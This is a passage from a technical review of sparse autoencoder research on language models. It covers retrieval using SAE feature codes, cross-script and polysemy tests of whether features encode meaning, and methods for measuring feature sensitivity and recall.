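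Two passages from the same document seldom mean the same thing. The eruption and the evacuation are different events, so a code that matched them would have captured a shared subject at most. The passages probably also share an author, a format and a style. They come from the Pile, which includes computer code, court opinions, medical abstracts and forum posts, so a code that captured only the type of document could rule out most of the pool.

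Recognising the type of document would not alone produce a score of 77%. If a tenth of the pool were the same type of document as the query, and the code did not distinguish these passages from one another, the partner would rank in the top five about 7% of the time. Recognising both the type of document and its broad subject might be enough, though, because a random pool of 749 passages will seldom include many others on a subject such as volcanoes. A harder test would add passages on the same subject from other documents of the same type.

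A result from Jiang and colleagues suggests that a more uniform pool could make a large difference. They used a token-level SAE and clustered short film summaries by the Jaccard overlap of their full SAE codes. The clusters mostly reflected how the summaries were written. One contained summaries that start with "A" or "An", and another contained summaries that start with "The story of". A dense text embedding grouped the same summaries by content, such as war stories or crime thrillers. Their SAE and task were different, but the result shows that wording can dominate the similarity between codes when every text is of the same type.

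Cross-Chunk also had an advantage over the other SAEs because it was trained to predict one passage from another in the same document. The test documents were new, but each query was related to its partner in the same way as the passages in training. Mean-Chunk, which never used the partner as a training target, also beat both token-level SAEs according to the paper, though by less than Cross-Chunk did. Encoding whole passages therefore seems to help even without training on partners.

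Wang and colleagues do not report a comparison that would separate the effect of the training task from that of the sparse code. To judge how well Cross-Chunk could predict a partner, they trained an ordinary dense network to make the same prediction. It explained 68% of the variance in the partner's average activation, which shows how much two passages from one document have in common. Ranking the pool by this network's predictions would provide the missing comparison, since it would show how well a dense model with the same training retrieves partners.

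Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) give a clearer measurement from medical search in *Explanations that Transfer*. They trained SAEs on text embeddings, which represent each text with a single vector. Besides penalising reconstruction error, their loss pulled a question's code towards the codes of passages that answer it and away from those of other passages. They scored the results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten. On the collection used for training, the BGE embedding model scored 53.1, and an SAE with 256 active features raised this to 60.5.

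Most of that gain probably came from the training on questions and answers. The researchers also trained a similar model without sparsity or extra dimensions. It did no better than the original embeddings when trained only on reconstruction, but adding the questions and answers raised its score by 7.5 points. The SAE's gain did not carry over to two other collections drawn from medical literature, where the SAE scored 2.6 and 3.4 points below the original embeddings. Some of Cross-Chunk's lead could also be specific to its task.

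Another test by Wang and colleagues supports this. They encoded 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields, compressed the codes to 50 dimensions, and counted how many of each paper's ten neighbours came from the same field. They skipped the closest neighbour, which would remove one near-duplicate if there were any. Randomly chosen neighbours would match the paper's field 12.5% of the time.

| SAE | Neighbours from the same field |
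|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 66.7% |
| Temporal | 67.8% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% |

Cross-Chunk's lead over Temporal is only 3 points here, compared with 13 in the search for partners. The token-level SAEs did better on economics and mathematics. The compression may have hidden some differences between the codes. Still, the results suggest that Cross-Chunk is much better at matching passages from the same document and only slightly better at grouping texts by subject.

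### Individual features of passage-level SAEs

Retrieval scores measure whole codes, so Wang and colleagues also examined single features. In the blinded assessment of meaning, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features passed, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK's. With 1,000 features from each SAE, the difference is far too large to be due to sampling. Temporal did no better than BatchTopK.

The assessment may be somewhat unfair to token-level SAEs. The judge, a language model, read ten passages that strongly activated a feature but did not see the activation values, so it could not tell which token had activated a token-level feature. If a feature responded to surgeons, and one passage was about a lawsuit and mentioned a surgeon once, the judge could easily miss the connection. A Mean-Chunk feature responds to the whole passage, which is also what the judge read.

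Mean-Chunk had twice as many high-level features as BatchTopK, but the same share of neighbours came from the right field for both. If we take the difference in features at face value, it had surprisingly little effect on the neighbours.

The researchers also tested whether a feature could detect a type of reasoning without its usual cue words. They had a language model write 500 passages for each of five types of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and induction. For each type, they used 400 passages to pick the feature in each SAE that best distinguished it from the other types and from ordinary text. They then set each feature's threshold so that at most 5% of a sample of ordinary documents exceeded it. A language model wrote two new versions of each remaining passage, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words and one that kept cue words but removed the reasoning.

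Without the cue words, Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the features from BatchTopK and Temporal each detected less than 5%. This is strong evidence that the token-level features depended on particular words. The evidence that Mean-Chunk's feature did not is weaker, because the researchers designed the rewrites around words that activated the token-level features. Mean-Chunk's feature might rely on other words, such as "abandoned" or "instead". To find out, the researchers would have to identify the words that contribute most to that feature and remove those too.

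Backtracking was also only one of the five types. The researchers calculated an overall score by averaging the share of passages detected without cue words and the share correctly ignored when only the cue words were present. A feature that was never active would score 50%, because it would get 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%. Temporal's features must often have responded to the cue words alone, even though they had the best recall on the original passages. Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0% at three of its settings, which is better but not far above 50%.

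The scoring method also affects the results. A token-level feature counted as active if it exceeded its threshold on any token in the document. When the researchers instead averaged its activation over stretches of 128 tokens and reset the threshold, BatchTopK detected 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages, but it also wrongly flagged 24 points fewer of the passages that contained only cue words.

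### Using features as search terms

In Latent Terms, Clavié and colleagues searched by SAE features instead of words. They started with a retriever, a model already trained to give questions and relevant documents similar representations. They trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the retriever's token activations, using general web text and no information about which documents answer which questions. To encode a text, they added up the SAE codes of its tokens and took the square root of each feature's total. They then ranked documents with BM25, counting features as if they were words.

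They tested this on BEIR, a standard set of 15 search collections. The table gives average nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Usual scoring | Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 41.5 | 47.4 |
| Nomic | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| BERT without retrieval training | – | 24.5 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 41.9. Latent Terms improved the results of Contriever and Nomic, which normally compress each text into a single vector, but worsened those of GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token. The largest improvement was on the LIMIT benchmark, where Contriever's Recall@20 rose from 2.7% to 51.0%. However, word matching alone is nearly enough to do well on LIMIT, so much of what the codes recovered may have been information about words.

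The method's performance depends heavily on the underlying model. With BERT, which had no retrieval training, the same method scored far below ordinary word matching. An SAE can make the information in a retriever easier to use, but most of that information has to be there already.

The choice of scoring formula matters almost as much. On five of the collections, Clavié and colleagues also ranked documents by the plain inner product of the codes. This scored 38.1 on average, compared with 58.2 for BM25 on the same codes and 58.0 for Nomic's usual scoring. The codes needed different weights, but we would have wrongly concluded from the inner product alone that they had lost much of the information needed for search. An inner product also favours long documents, so cosine similarity might have done better.

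To find out what the features represent, the researchers had a language model sort them into three types. They checked 500 of its decisions and agreed with all of them.

| Type | Share of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | about a third | "bridge" in the names of bridges |
| Narrow semantic | about 10% | "buy", "bought" and "purchase" |
| Broad topical | the rest | prehistoric times, ancient Egyptians |

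Only the narrow semantic features group different ways of expressing the same idea. A broad topical feature can help find documents about archaeology, but it would not distinguish a passage about dating a pot from one about robbing a tomb. So the system retrieves documents well even though about nine tenths of its features are lexical or too broad to identify a specific idea.

In *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) compared features with words more directly. Their system, SPLARE, encodes texts with a public SAE for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They left the SAE unchanged but trained the language model for search, so that its activations would produce more useful codes. A query can have up to 40 active features and a document up to 400. The main baseline uses the same language model and training, but each dimension of its codes corresponds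 to a token in the model's vocabulary.

The table gives average scores on four sets of search tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. In XTREME-UP, the queries are in languages with little available text and the documents are in English. Its score is MRR@10, which depends only on the rank of the first correct document. The other three rows give nDCG@10.

| Tasks | SPLARE | Token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
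| English | 59.3 | 58.9 |
| Multilingual | 62.3 | 61.7 |
| XTREME-UP | 58.6 | 56.2 |
| Computer code | 63.0 | 64.3 |

SPLARE's advantage is clearest when the query and the document are in different languages, where features for meaning should help most. On the English and multilingual tasks, a system whose dimensions are tokens by design comes within a point of SPLARE, so a good score on these tasks is little evidence that a system's features are conceptual. The strongest dense model in the comparison, Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, scored 70.9 on the multilingual tasks.

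One example is a Tamil question about how many Indians died under British rule. SPLARE ranked the correct document, about the Indian Army in the Second World War, fourth, while the baseline ranked it 23rd. The SAE features that contributed most had labels about India, colonial powers and military casualties, but also about "unique local accommodation" and "corporate structure and business dynamics". These odd labels may have been poor from the start. They were also written before Formal and colleagues changed the language model. Although the SAE was kept fixed, its input changed, so a feature may now respond to different texts from those used to label it.

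### Searching for a property

Jiang and colleagues' retrieval system depends much more on what each feature represents. A user describes a property that the texts should have, such as "the model is stuck in a repetitive loop". The system finds features with labels similar to this description, a language model discards the irrelevant ones, and the system ranks texts by a weighted sum of the rest. It does not compare whole codes, so the thousands of unrelated features cannot affect the ranking.

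They tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts each, with 30 to 50 properties per collection, and had a language model decide which texts had each property. The measure was average precision. With R(q) as the set of texts relevant to query q,

AP = (1/|R(q)|) Σ_k Precision@k

where the sum runs only over the positions k at which a relevant text appears. A perfect ranking scores 1, and relevant texts lower in the list reduce the score. The baselines included BM25 and several dense embeddings. In the strongest, a language model wrote example phrases that might appear in a matching text, and an OpenAI embedding model searched for texts similar to those phrases.

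| Collection | OpenAI embeddings | SAE features | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The average score is 0.438 for the SAE and 0.416 for the embeddings. The researchers chose the settings for both methods on these same collections, so the scores are probably a little too high. Combining the two rankings gave the best result on five of the six collections, which suggests the two methods find different texts.

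For the query about repetitive loops, the top result from the simpler embedding search, which used no example phrases, was a text about a model whose memory was becoming corrupted. The SAE search returned a French text that repeated "de la peur" over and over. The French text is itself repetitive, whereas the other text discusses a similar problem. Matching words would not have found the French text, since it contains neither "repetitive" nor "loop".

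However, many of the properties concern form rather than meaning. In chatbot prompts, two of the three largest improvements were for mixing languages and containing emojis. For prompts that ask open-ended philosophical questions, the SAE scored 0.114, compared with 0.577 for the embeddings. But the SAE was much better at finding stories about time travel (0.721 compared with 0.386). A high average could come from features for concepts, formatting or both, so it helps to look at the results for each property.

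A single feature was seldom enough. The system performed poorly when it gave almost all the weight to the feature with the best-matching label, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to labels that are too narrow and imprecise. A group of features can together represent a property even if none of them matches it well.

### Why lexical features can still retrieve well

A search system adds up evidence from many features and succeeds if the right document gets the highest total, so no single feature has to identify the subject. Suppose a query activates ten broad features, each active on a tenth of all passages, and its partner shares six of them. If the features were independent, the probability that an unrelated passage shared six or more would be about 0.00015. In a pool with 748 unrelated passages, only about 0.1 would do so on average, so the partner would usually rank first, even if none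 of the ten features were more specific than "medicine" or "court cases". Real features tend to occur together, which makes the separation less sharp, but the same principle applies.

Lexical features do little harm in such a search and often help. If a query about a volcano activates a feature for the word "ash", it raises the score of every passage that contains the word. Each word usually raises the scores of different unrelated passages, so few of them get a high total. In ordinary searches, relevant documents share words with the query, and a feature for a rare name can be the best evidence that a document is relevant. BM25 on words scored slightly higher on BEIR than Contriever with its usual scoring.

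A dimension named after a word can also respond to more than that word. In the Tamil example, the baseline's strongest matches were English tokens such as "Indian", "casualties" and "British", which the language model had activated even though the Tamil query contained none of them. The term "lexical" describes how such a dimension is labelled, and only a test on other wordings can show what activates it.

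A feature that combines two meanings can still be useful. For stories in which a spirit takes over someone's body, the SAE search by Jiang and colleagues scored 0.292 and the embeddings scored 0.081. The feature that best matched the query was labelled "Possession (both ownership and supernatural control)". It seems to respond to the word "possession" in two unrelated meanings, which should disqualify it as a conceptual feature, but in a collection of short stories its presence is a useful clue.

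Clavié and colleagues removed the most frequently active features, whatever their type, and repeated the search. Removing the top 1% lowered nDCG@10 by only 1.0%, while removing the top 10% lowered it by 8.3%. A more informative test would use their three feature types to remove only the lexical features, then measure the effect on searches for passages that share few words with the query. If the score hardly changed, the other features were enough to find the related passages.

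Adding up evidence can let several features for words outweigh the one that matters. Bouchacourt and Brison give the example of a question about what laboratory monitoring newborns need, and how often, when they take retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The fourth result was a passage about monitoring acne patients that never mentions children. It strongly activated features labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", and it repeats those words or close relatives throughout. The passage with the answer, which recommends testing blood lipids and liver function every three months, ranked 23rd. It doesn't use the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". The features for laboratories and surveillance were inactive, and only the feature for infant health favoured it.

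## The same sentence in two scripts, and one word with two meanings

Passages from the same document are only loosely related, so a poor match between their codes is hard to interpret. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed mapping converts one into the other without changing a word. For example, "The doctor was late" is "Lekar je kasnio" or "Лекар је каснио". Both mean the same thing, but a language model's tokenizer splits them into completely different tokens. A feature that responds only to the token for "Lekar" will therefore not activate on the Cyrillic version.

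A word with two meanings gives the opposite test, because the token stays the same while the meaning changes, and a conceptual feature should pass both tests.

### Changing the script but not the words

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared active sets in five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Karne used 30 English sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate translated them into Serbian in Cyrillic, and the mapping then converted the Cyrillic to Latin. Karne encoded the last token of each sentence with an SAE of 65,536 features and measured the Jaccard overlap between active sets.

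The table shows the results for Serbian, averaged over the layers tested and over both scripts or directions.

| Compared with the original sentence | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, other script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
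| Unrelated sentence, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentence, other script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Averaged over all models, the same sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.54 for a paraphrase in the same script. Karne concludes that changing the script alters the active set less than paraphrasing does. That holds only for the three larger models. At 1B the two changes had about the same effect, and at 270M changing the script had more effect than paraphrasing. In the smallest model, a sentence overlapped with the same sentence in the other script hardly more than with an unrelated sentence in its own script (0.50 against 0.48). In the largest, sharing a script did not increase the overlap between unrelated sentences.

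The overlaps may be high because the models were trained on the same texts in both scripts and learned to link the copies. Karne replies that a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other will rarely have appeared together, yet their overlap averaged 0.47, well above the 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The models were therefore probably not relying on memorized pairs of sentences. But they could still have learned the correspondence between the scripts word by word, and a paraphrase often keeps some of the original words.

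A feature that fires on the word "lekar" in either alphabet would pass the script test without being conceptual, because it wouldn't fire on the synonym "doktor". Paraphrases in the other script are therefore better evidence that features represent meaning than exact copies are. In the 27B model, changing the wording lowered the overlap to 0.50, and changing the script as well lowered it only to 0.47.

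Many of the codes may also have come from an identical last token, because sentences normally end in a full stop, which is the same character in both scripts. Features for the end of a sentence would then raise every overlap in the table. Comparing the results with those for unrelated sentences corrects for this, so the gaps are more informative than the overlaps themselves.

Serbian may also be an easy case, because its speakers use both scripts every day and a model has plenty of chances to learn that they are equivalent. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which software converted several languages to Latin letters. In Gemma-2-2B, the features associated with a language in its usual script overlapped little with those for the romanised text. Part of the difference from Karne's result probably arises because that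 experiment compared only language-specific features, which are the most likely to depend on script, whereas Karne compared whole active sets.

### Changing the language too

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, repeated the comparison with 300 sentences from FLORES+, a public collection of professionally translated texts. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length.

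This factorial design lets researchers change one property at a time. The table gives overlaps averaged across all layers of Gemma 3 27B, for SAEs with 16,384 features.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | wording | about 0.65 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
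| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | all of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

The paper's headline comparison is an overlap of 0.57 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, against 0.13 between unrelated sentences. However, 0.57 comes from the single best layer, in the lower middle of the network, while 0.13 is an average over layers. The average for paraphrases is 0.39, which is still three times the overlap of unrelated sentences. Since the English and Russian sentences share almost nothing on the surface, this is the strongest evidence in either study that many features depend on meaning.

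The ranking of script changes against wording changes is less certain, because Karne measured script changes in Serbian and wording changes in English. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the script gave an average of 0.48 and changing the wording gave between 0.4 and 0.6 depending on the layer, so any advantage for script in that model is small at best.

The results also depend on pooling. When Karne kept each feature's maximum over the sentence instead of using the last token, overlaps came close to 1 whether or not the sentences were related. With the mean, the overlaps varied erratically from layer to layer. A researcher who tried only the maximum would have concluded that the codes contain almost no information about meaning.

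### How sets can overlap while single features fail

An overlap of 0.57 sounds like strong agreement, but it leaves room for many failures. If two active sets have the same size and share a fraction r of their features, then

J = r / (2 − r), or equivalently r = 2J / (1 + J)

An overlap of 0.57 therefore means that the texts share 73% of their features, and 0.39 means 56%. Karne's SAEs had about 22 active features per text in a middle layer. If two texts with 22 features each share 16, their overlap is 16/28, or 0.57. The other six are missing from the translation. Unrelated texts would share about five, so some of the 16 may have little to do with the subject.

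The overlap is the same whichever six features are missing. They could be different for every sentence, or a feature labelled "diseases" could be missing from every sentence about disease.

Karne tested this on features whose labels describe a subject. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website of automatically labelled features. A feature qualified for a sentence if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and a language model confirmed that its label was about content. Karne then counted how often each qualifying feature was inactive on other versions of that sentence.

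| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed 30.1% of the Serbian sentences on average, about four times the rate for reworded English. The gap was wider in the deepest layer tested in Gemma 3 1B, where the features missed 53.8% of the Serbian sentences and 5.9% of the reworded English ones. One feature labelled "mice" was active on an English sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes, and on its Russian and Serbian Latin versions, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version.

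The factor of four probably overstates how badly the features handle Serbian in particular. Each feature was selected because it worked on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence, so those two languages had an advantage, and any third language might have done worse. Selecting features on English and Serbian and then testing them on Russian would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

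This problem doesn't affect the difference between the two Serbian scripts. If anything, the selection favoured Cyrillic, because Russian uses it too, yet the features missed Cyrillic more often than Latin in the deeper layers. Karne suggests that the cause is training data. English accounts for roughly 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. One estimate puts Serbian web text at 70% Latin. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data.

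Some misses were not failures to detect the labelled concept. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had been active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In such cases the label was incomplete, so the missing Serbian activation is little evidence about how the feature responds to emergencies. A related feature may also have been active instead, or the same feature may have been active earlier in the sentence, since the code covers only the last token.

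Other researchers find a similar mixture when they look for the features of one subject in several languages. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, reports that the features most associated with toxicity overlap more between related languages than between distant ones. The overlap is greatest in the middle layers. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) lists the 100 features most associated with slang in each of three languages. At one layer, nine features were on all three lists, 32 were on two and 209 were on only one. Shuffling the labels left an average of 0.74 features on all three lists, so the shared group is real but small. The cut-off at 100 makes the group look somewhat smaller than it is, because a feature ranked 95th in one language and 105th in another counts as unshared.

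Keeping only the features that a text shares with its translation can improve comparisons between texts. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, encoded short descriptions of categories such as "Author" from several databases about conferences. They then measured how well the similarity between codes correlated with experts' matches of categories across the databases. With English alone, the correlation was 0.09. When they translated each description into French and kept only the features active in both languages, it rose to 0.39. For longer descriptions, French raised it only from 0.18 to 0.20, though Chinese raised it to 0.35.

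These gains do not show that the surviving features are conceptual. For "Author", the three features that survived translation into Chinese had labels about other things: the token "Sant", numerical outputs, and the token "N". Either the labels are wrong or the method works partly through features that have nothing to do with authors.

### Keeping the word but changing the meaning

Translations test only whether a feature survives a change of form. Testing the other condition for a conceptual feature requires texts that look alike but mean different things. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from an existing collection of ambiguous words, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as when "space" refers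 to a gap between teeth and a clearing in a jungle. In the other half, the meanings differ, as when "space" refers to a gap between teeth and the place where astronauts walk.

The researchers put each sentence and its target word into a fixed template, encoded the activation at the target word, and noted the most active feature. The top feature should be the same when the meanings match and different when they don't. The table restates their results for three public SAEs as the share of pairs with the same top feature.

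| Language model | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% |

For GPT-2 small, the top feature depended somewhat on meaning, but it did not separate most pairs with different meanings. For the other two models, meaning made a difference of only four percentage points, which could easily be chance with 556 pairs of each kind. The comparison between models is not quite fair, because Minegishi and colleagues chose words that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps whole.

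They also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small to find out which designs separate meanings best. The standard type, known as ReLU, did better than TopK and than JumpReLU, which removes even positive scores if they fall below a threshold. Their measure was F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning, and recall is the share of pairs with the same meaning that have the same top feature:

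F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In layer 4, ReLU scored 0.76, JumpReLU about 0.66 and the TopK versions 0.62 to 0.66. An SAE with the same top feature for every pair would score 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Only ReLU scored higher than such an SAE, which can't distinguish between meanings. One JumpReLU version behaved almost the same way, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50.

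F1 understates TopK's performance, however, because it does not directly count the pairs whose different meanings are correctly separated. The precision and recall of the version with 384 active features imply that its top feature changed in about 73% of the pairs with different meanings and stayed the same in 62% of the others. Its accuracy was therefore about 67%, close to the 66% that the researchers report for a ReLU SAE of the same size. In layer 6, the accuracy of the same TopK design was only about 52%. The evidence does not support a general ranking of SAE types, particularly since the ReLU version had 531 active features on average, far more than most SAEs in use.

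Accuracy rose from 60% to 67% as the number of SAE features grew eightfold, then levelled off. Deeper layers separated different meanings more often, from about the sixth layer onwards, as one would expect if the model computes a word's meaning gradually from its context. But a high rate of separation is not enough by itself, because an SAE whose top feature was random would separate every pair, whether the meanings were different or the same.

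The researchers also found that SAE codes for different meanings of a word were further apart, by cosine distance, than the dense activations were. They take this as a sign that SAEs disentangle meanings. The evidence would be more convincing if they had also measured pairs where the word has the same meaning, because sparse codes could be further apart in general.

The top feature is only a small part of a code. If a feature for the token "space" is the strongest in every sentence, the SAE fails the test even when weaker features for astronomy and for gaps work perfectly. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, therefore looked at all the active features. For each feature and each word with two senses, they compared the average strengths μ_A and μ_B, relative to the spread σ within each sense:

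d = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ

They called a feature sense-blind if d was below 0.5. Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of active features were sense-blind in SAEs for GPT-2, and 19% to 36% in SAEs for the larger Pythia-410M. An SAE with four times as many features gave almost the same result. Most active features therefore responded at least somewhat differently to the two senses, a better result than we would expect from the top feature alone.

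But a feature can respond similarly to both senses of a word without being lexical. One feature that Ait Hou and Hwa say encodes word form responded similarly to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature for any one word would not be active on 232 of them, so this one may well track something grammatical, or a property that most sentences share.

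They also ran both kinds of comparison together, though on neurons instead of SAE features. They paired sentences that shared a word but not a meaning, and sentences that shared a meaning but not a word. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the shared word produced more similar activations than the shared meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. Running this design on SAE codes would show directly whether words or meanings have more influence on a neighbour list.

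Some mixed features seem to depend on how the SAE was trained. In a case study, *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes an SAE feature for Gemma 2 9B that responded to both baked cookies and browser cookies. An SAE trained with a penalty on features that can be broken down into others had a separate feature for each meaning.

### Making each sentence find its counterpart

A nearest-neighbour search finds a sentence's translation only if the translation overlaps with the sentence more than every other candidate does. Average overlaps do not show whether this happens. Suppose a sentence and its translation have an overlap of 0.39, and unrelated candidates average 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.08 (an invented figure). If the overlaps are normally distributed, the highest overlap among 299 unrelated candidates will be about 0.36. The translation would still come first in a typical case, but if its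 overlap were slightly below average, it could easily rank below an unrelated candidate.

Translated texts make this search easy to set up because each query has exactly one correct answer. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (Rooryck, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 997 FLORES+ sentences in English, Dutch and Chinese, averaged each sentence's token activations, and checked whether its nearest neighbour in another language was its own translation. A random choice would be right 0.1% of the time. The paper used dense activations, but the same procedure works with SAE codes.

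To stop hubs from taking first place too often, they adjusted the cosine similarity between a query x and a candidate y:

score(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average similarity between x and its few closest candidates in the other language, and r(y) is the same for y. A hub has a large r, which lowers its score.

Models can fail this check badly. In tests by Rooryck and colleagues, small models trained on ordinary documents in the three languages found the right translation between English and Chinese only 5.5% of the time. Models whose training texts also mixed languages within a document found it 61.4% of the time. These models are far smaller than those for which most public SAEs exist, but the test clearly measures something, since similar models score so differently on it.

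If the nearest-neighbour test were applied to Karne's 300 sentences, the search would have to pick out the Cyrillic version of each Serbian Latin sentence from 300 candidates, and chance Recall@1 would be 0.3%. The test would still need a lexical baseline, because news sentences often contain dates and quantities, and digits look the same in both scripts. A search that matched only numbers would therefore find some of the right answers.

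The choice of pool matters just as much. Features for the script favour no candidate if the pool contains only Cyrillic sentences, but they give every unrelated Latin sentence an advantage over the correct answer if it contains both scripts. In the smallest Gemma model, the average overlap was 0.48 between unrelated sentences in the same script and 0.50 between exact copies in different scripts, so many unrelated Latin sentences would probably rank above the correct answer. Adding sentences that use one of the query's words in another sense would make the test harder still. For a query about the space between someone's teeth, the translation would have to rank above a sentence about astronauts in space.

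## Rewritten texts that a feature should still recognise

Because every sentence had a known translation, Karne could count the translations that a feature missed. The usual list of a feature's strongest examples contains only texts that activated the feature, so it doesn't show which texts the feature missed.

Suppose a corpus of 1,000 texts includes 100 about medical people, and an invented "medical people" feature responds like this:

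| The text mentions | Texts | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| a doctor | 40 | 16 |
| a nurse | 20 | 4 |
| a surgeon or midwife | 40 | 0 |
| no medical person | 900 | 0 |

All 20 texts that activate the feature are about medical people, so its precision is 1. Someone could read all 20 without finding a fault in the label. But the feature fails to activate on 80 of the 100 texts it should respond to, so its recall is 0.2. A monitor that relied on this feature would raise no false alarms but would miss 80% of cases.

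Measuring recall directly requires someone to define the concept and label the whole corpus. With thousands of features, that is rarely practical.

### Generating texts that resemble the examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write the missing texts instead. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples, and they estimate it in four steps:

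1. Search 2 million tokens of text for places where the feature is active, and keep 15 short excerpts. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a sample that favours stronger activations.
2. Mark the activating tokens and ask GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write new texts of the same kind.
3. Run ten of the new texts through the language model and the SAE.
4. Count the share that activate the feature.

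The prompt contains no label for the feature. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were often too general. Leaving the label out also prevents misses caused by bad labels, which accounted for some of Karne's misses.

The researchers applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most of the 2,061 features they scored had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose labels predicted their activations very well, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The paper describes this as many interpretable features having poor sensitivity, though it is only 6% of them. Someone who chooses features by reading their examples cannot tell which ones these are. Sensitivity was only weakly correlated with the interpretability score (0.24), and hardly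 at all with how often a feature was active.

When a feature does not activate on a rewritten text, that counts against the feature only if the text resembles the feature's activating examples. Annotators checked this by comparing each text with those examples, without knowing where the text came from.

| Text shown | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, but did not activate the feature | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples |
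| Real activating text | 24 | 83% indistinguishable from the examples |
| Generated for some other feature | 16 | all weakly related or unrelated |

Annotators judged only one of the 62 missed texts to be unrelated, so irrelevant text clearly doesn't explain most of the misses. The measured gap is four points (79% versus 83%), but with so few real examples for comparison, the true gap could be as large as 20 points. The language model wasn't simply copying the examples either. A new text and an example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two real examples.

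Some misses seem to be artefacts. In about 30% of the new texts, the token that should have activated the feature had at most five tokens before it, and misses were more common in these texts. Eight features had excellent interpretability scores but a sensitivity of zero. Three of them may have scored zero because the new texts opened with the target words, so the language model had no preceding context.

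### Why a feature for a word can score perfectly

A feature's sensitivity depends on which examples the language model is given to imitate. In the invented case, 80% of the activating texts mention doctors and 20% mention nurses, so a model that copied this mixture would write eight texts about doctors and two about nurses. If the feature still activated on 40% of the doctor texts and 20% of the nurse texts, its sensitivity would be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.36. This is higher than its recall of 0.2 because none of the new texts would mention a surgeon or a midwife.

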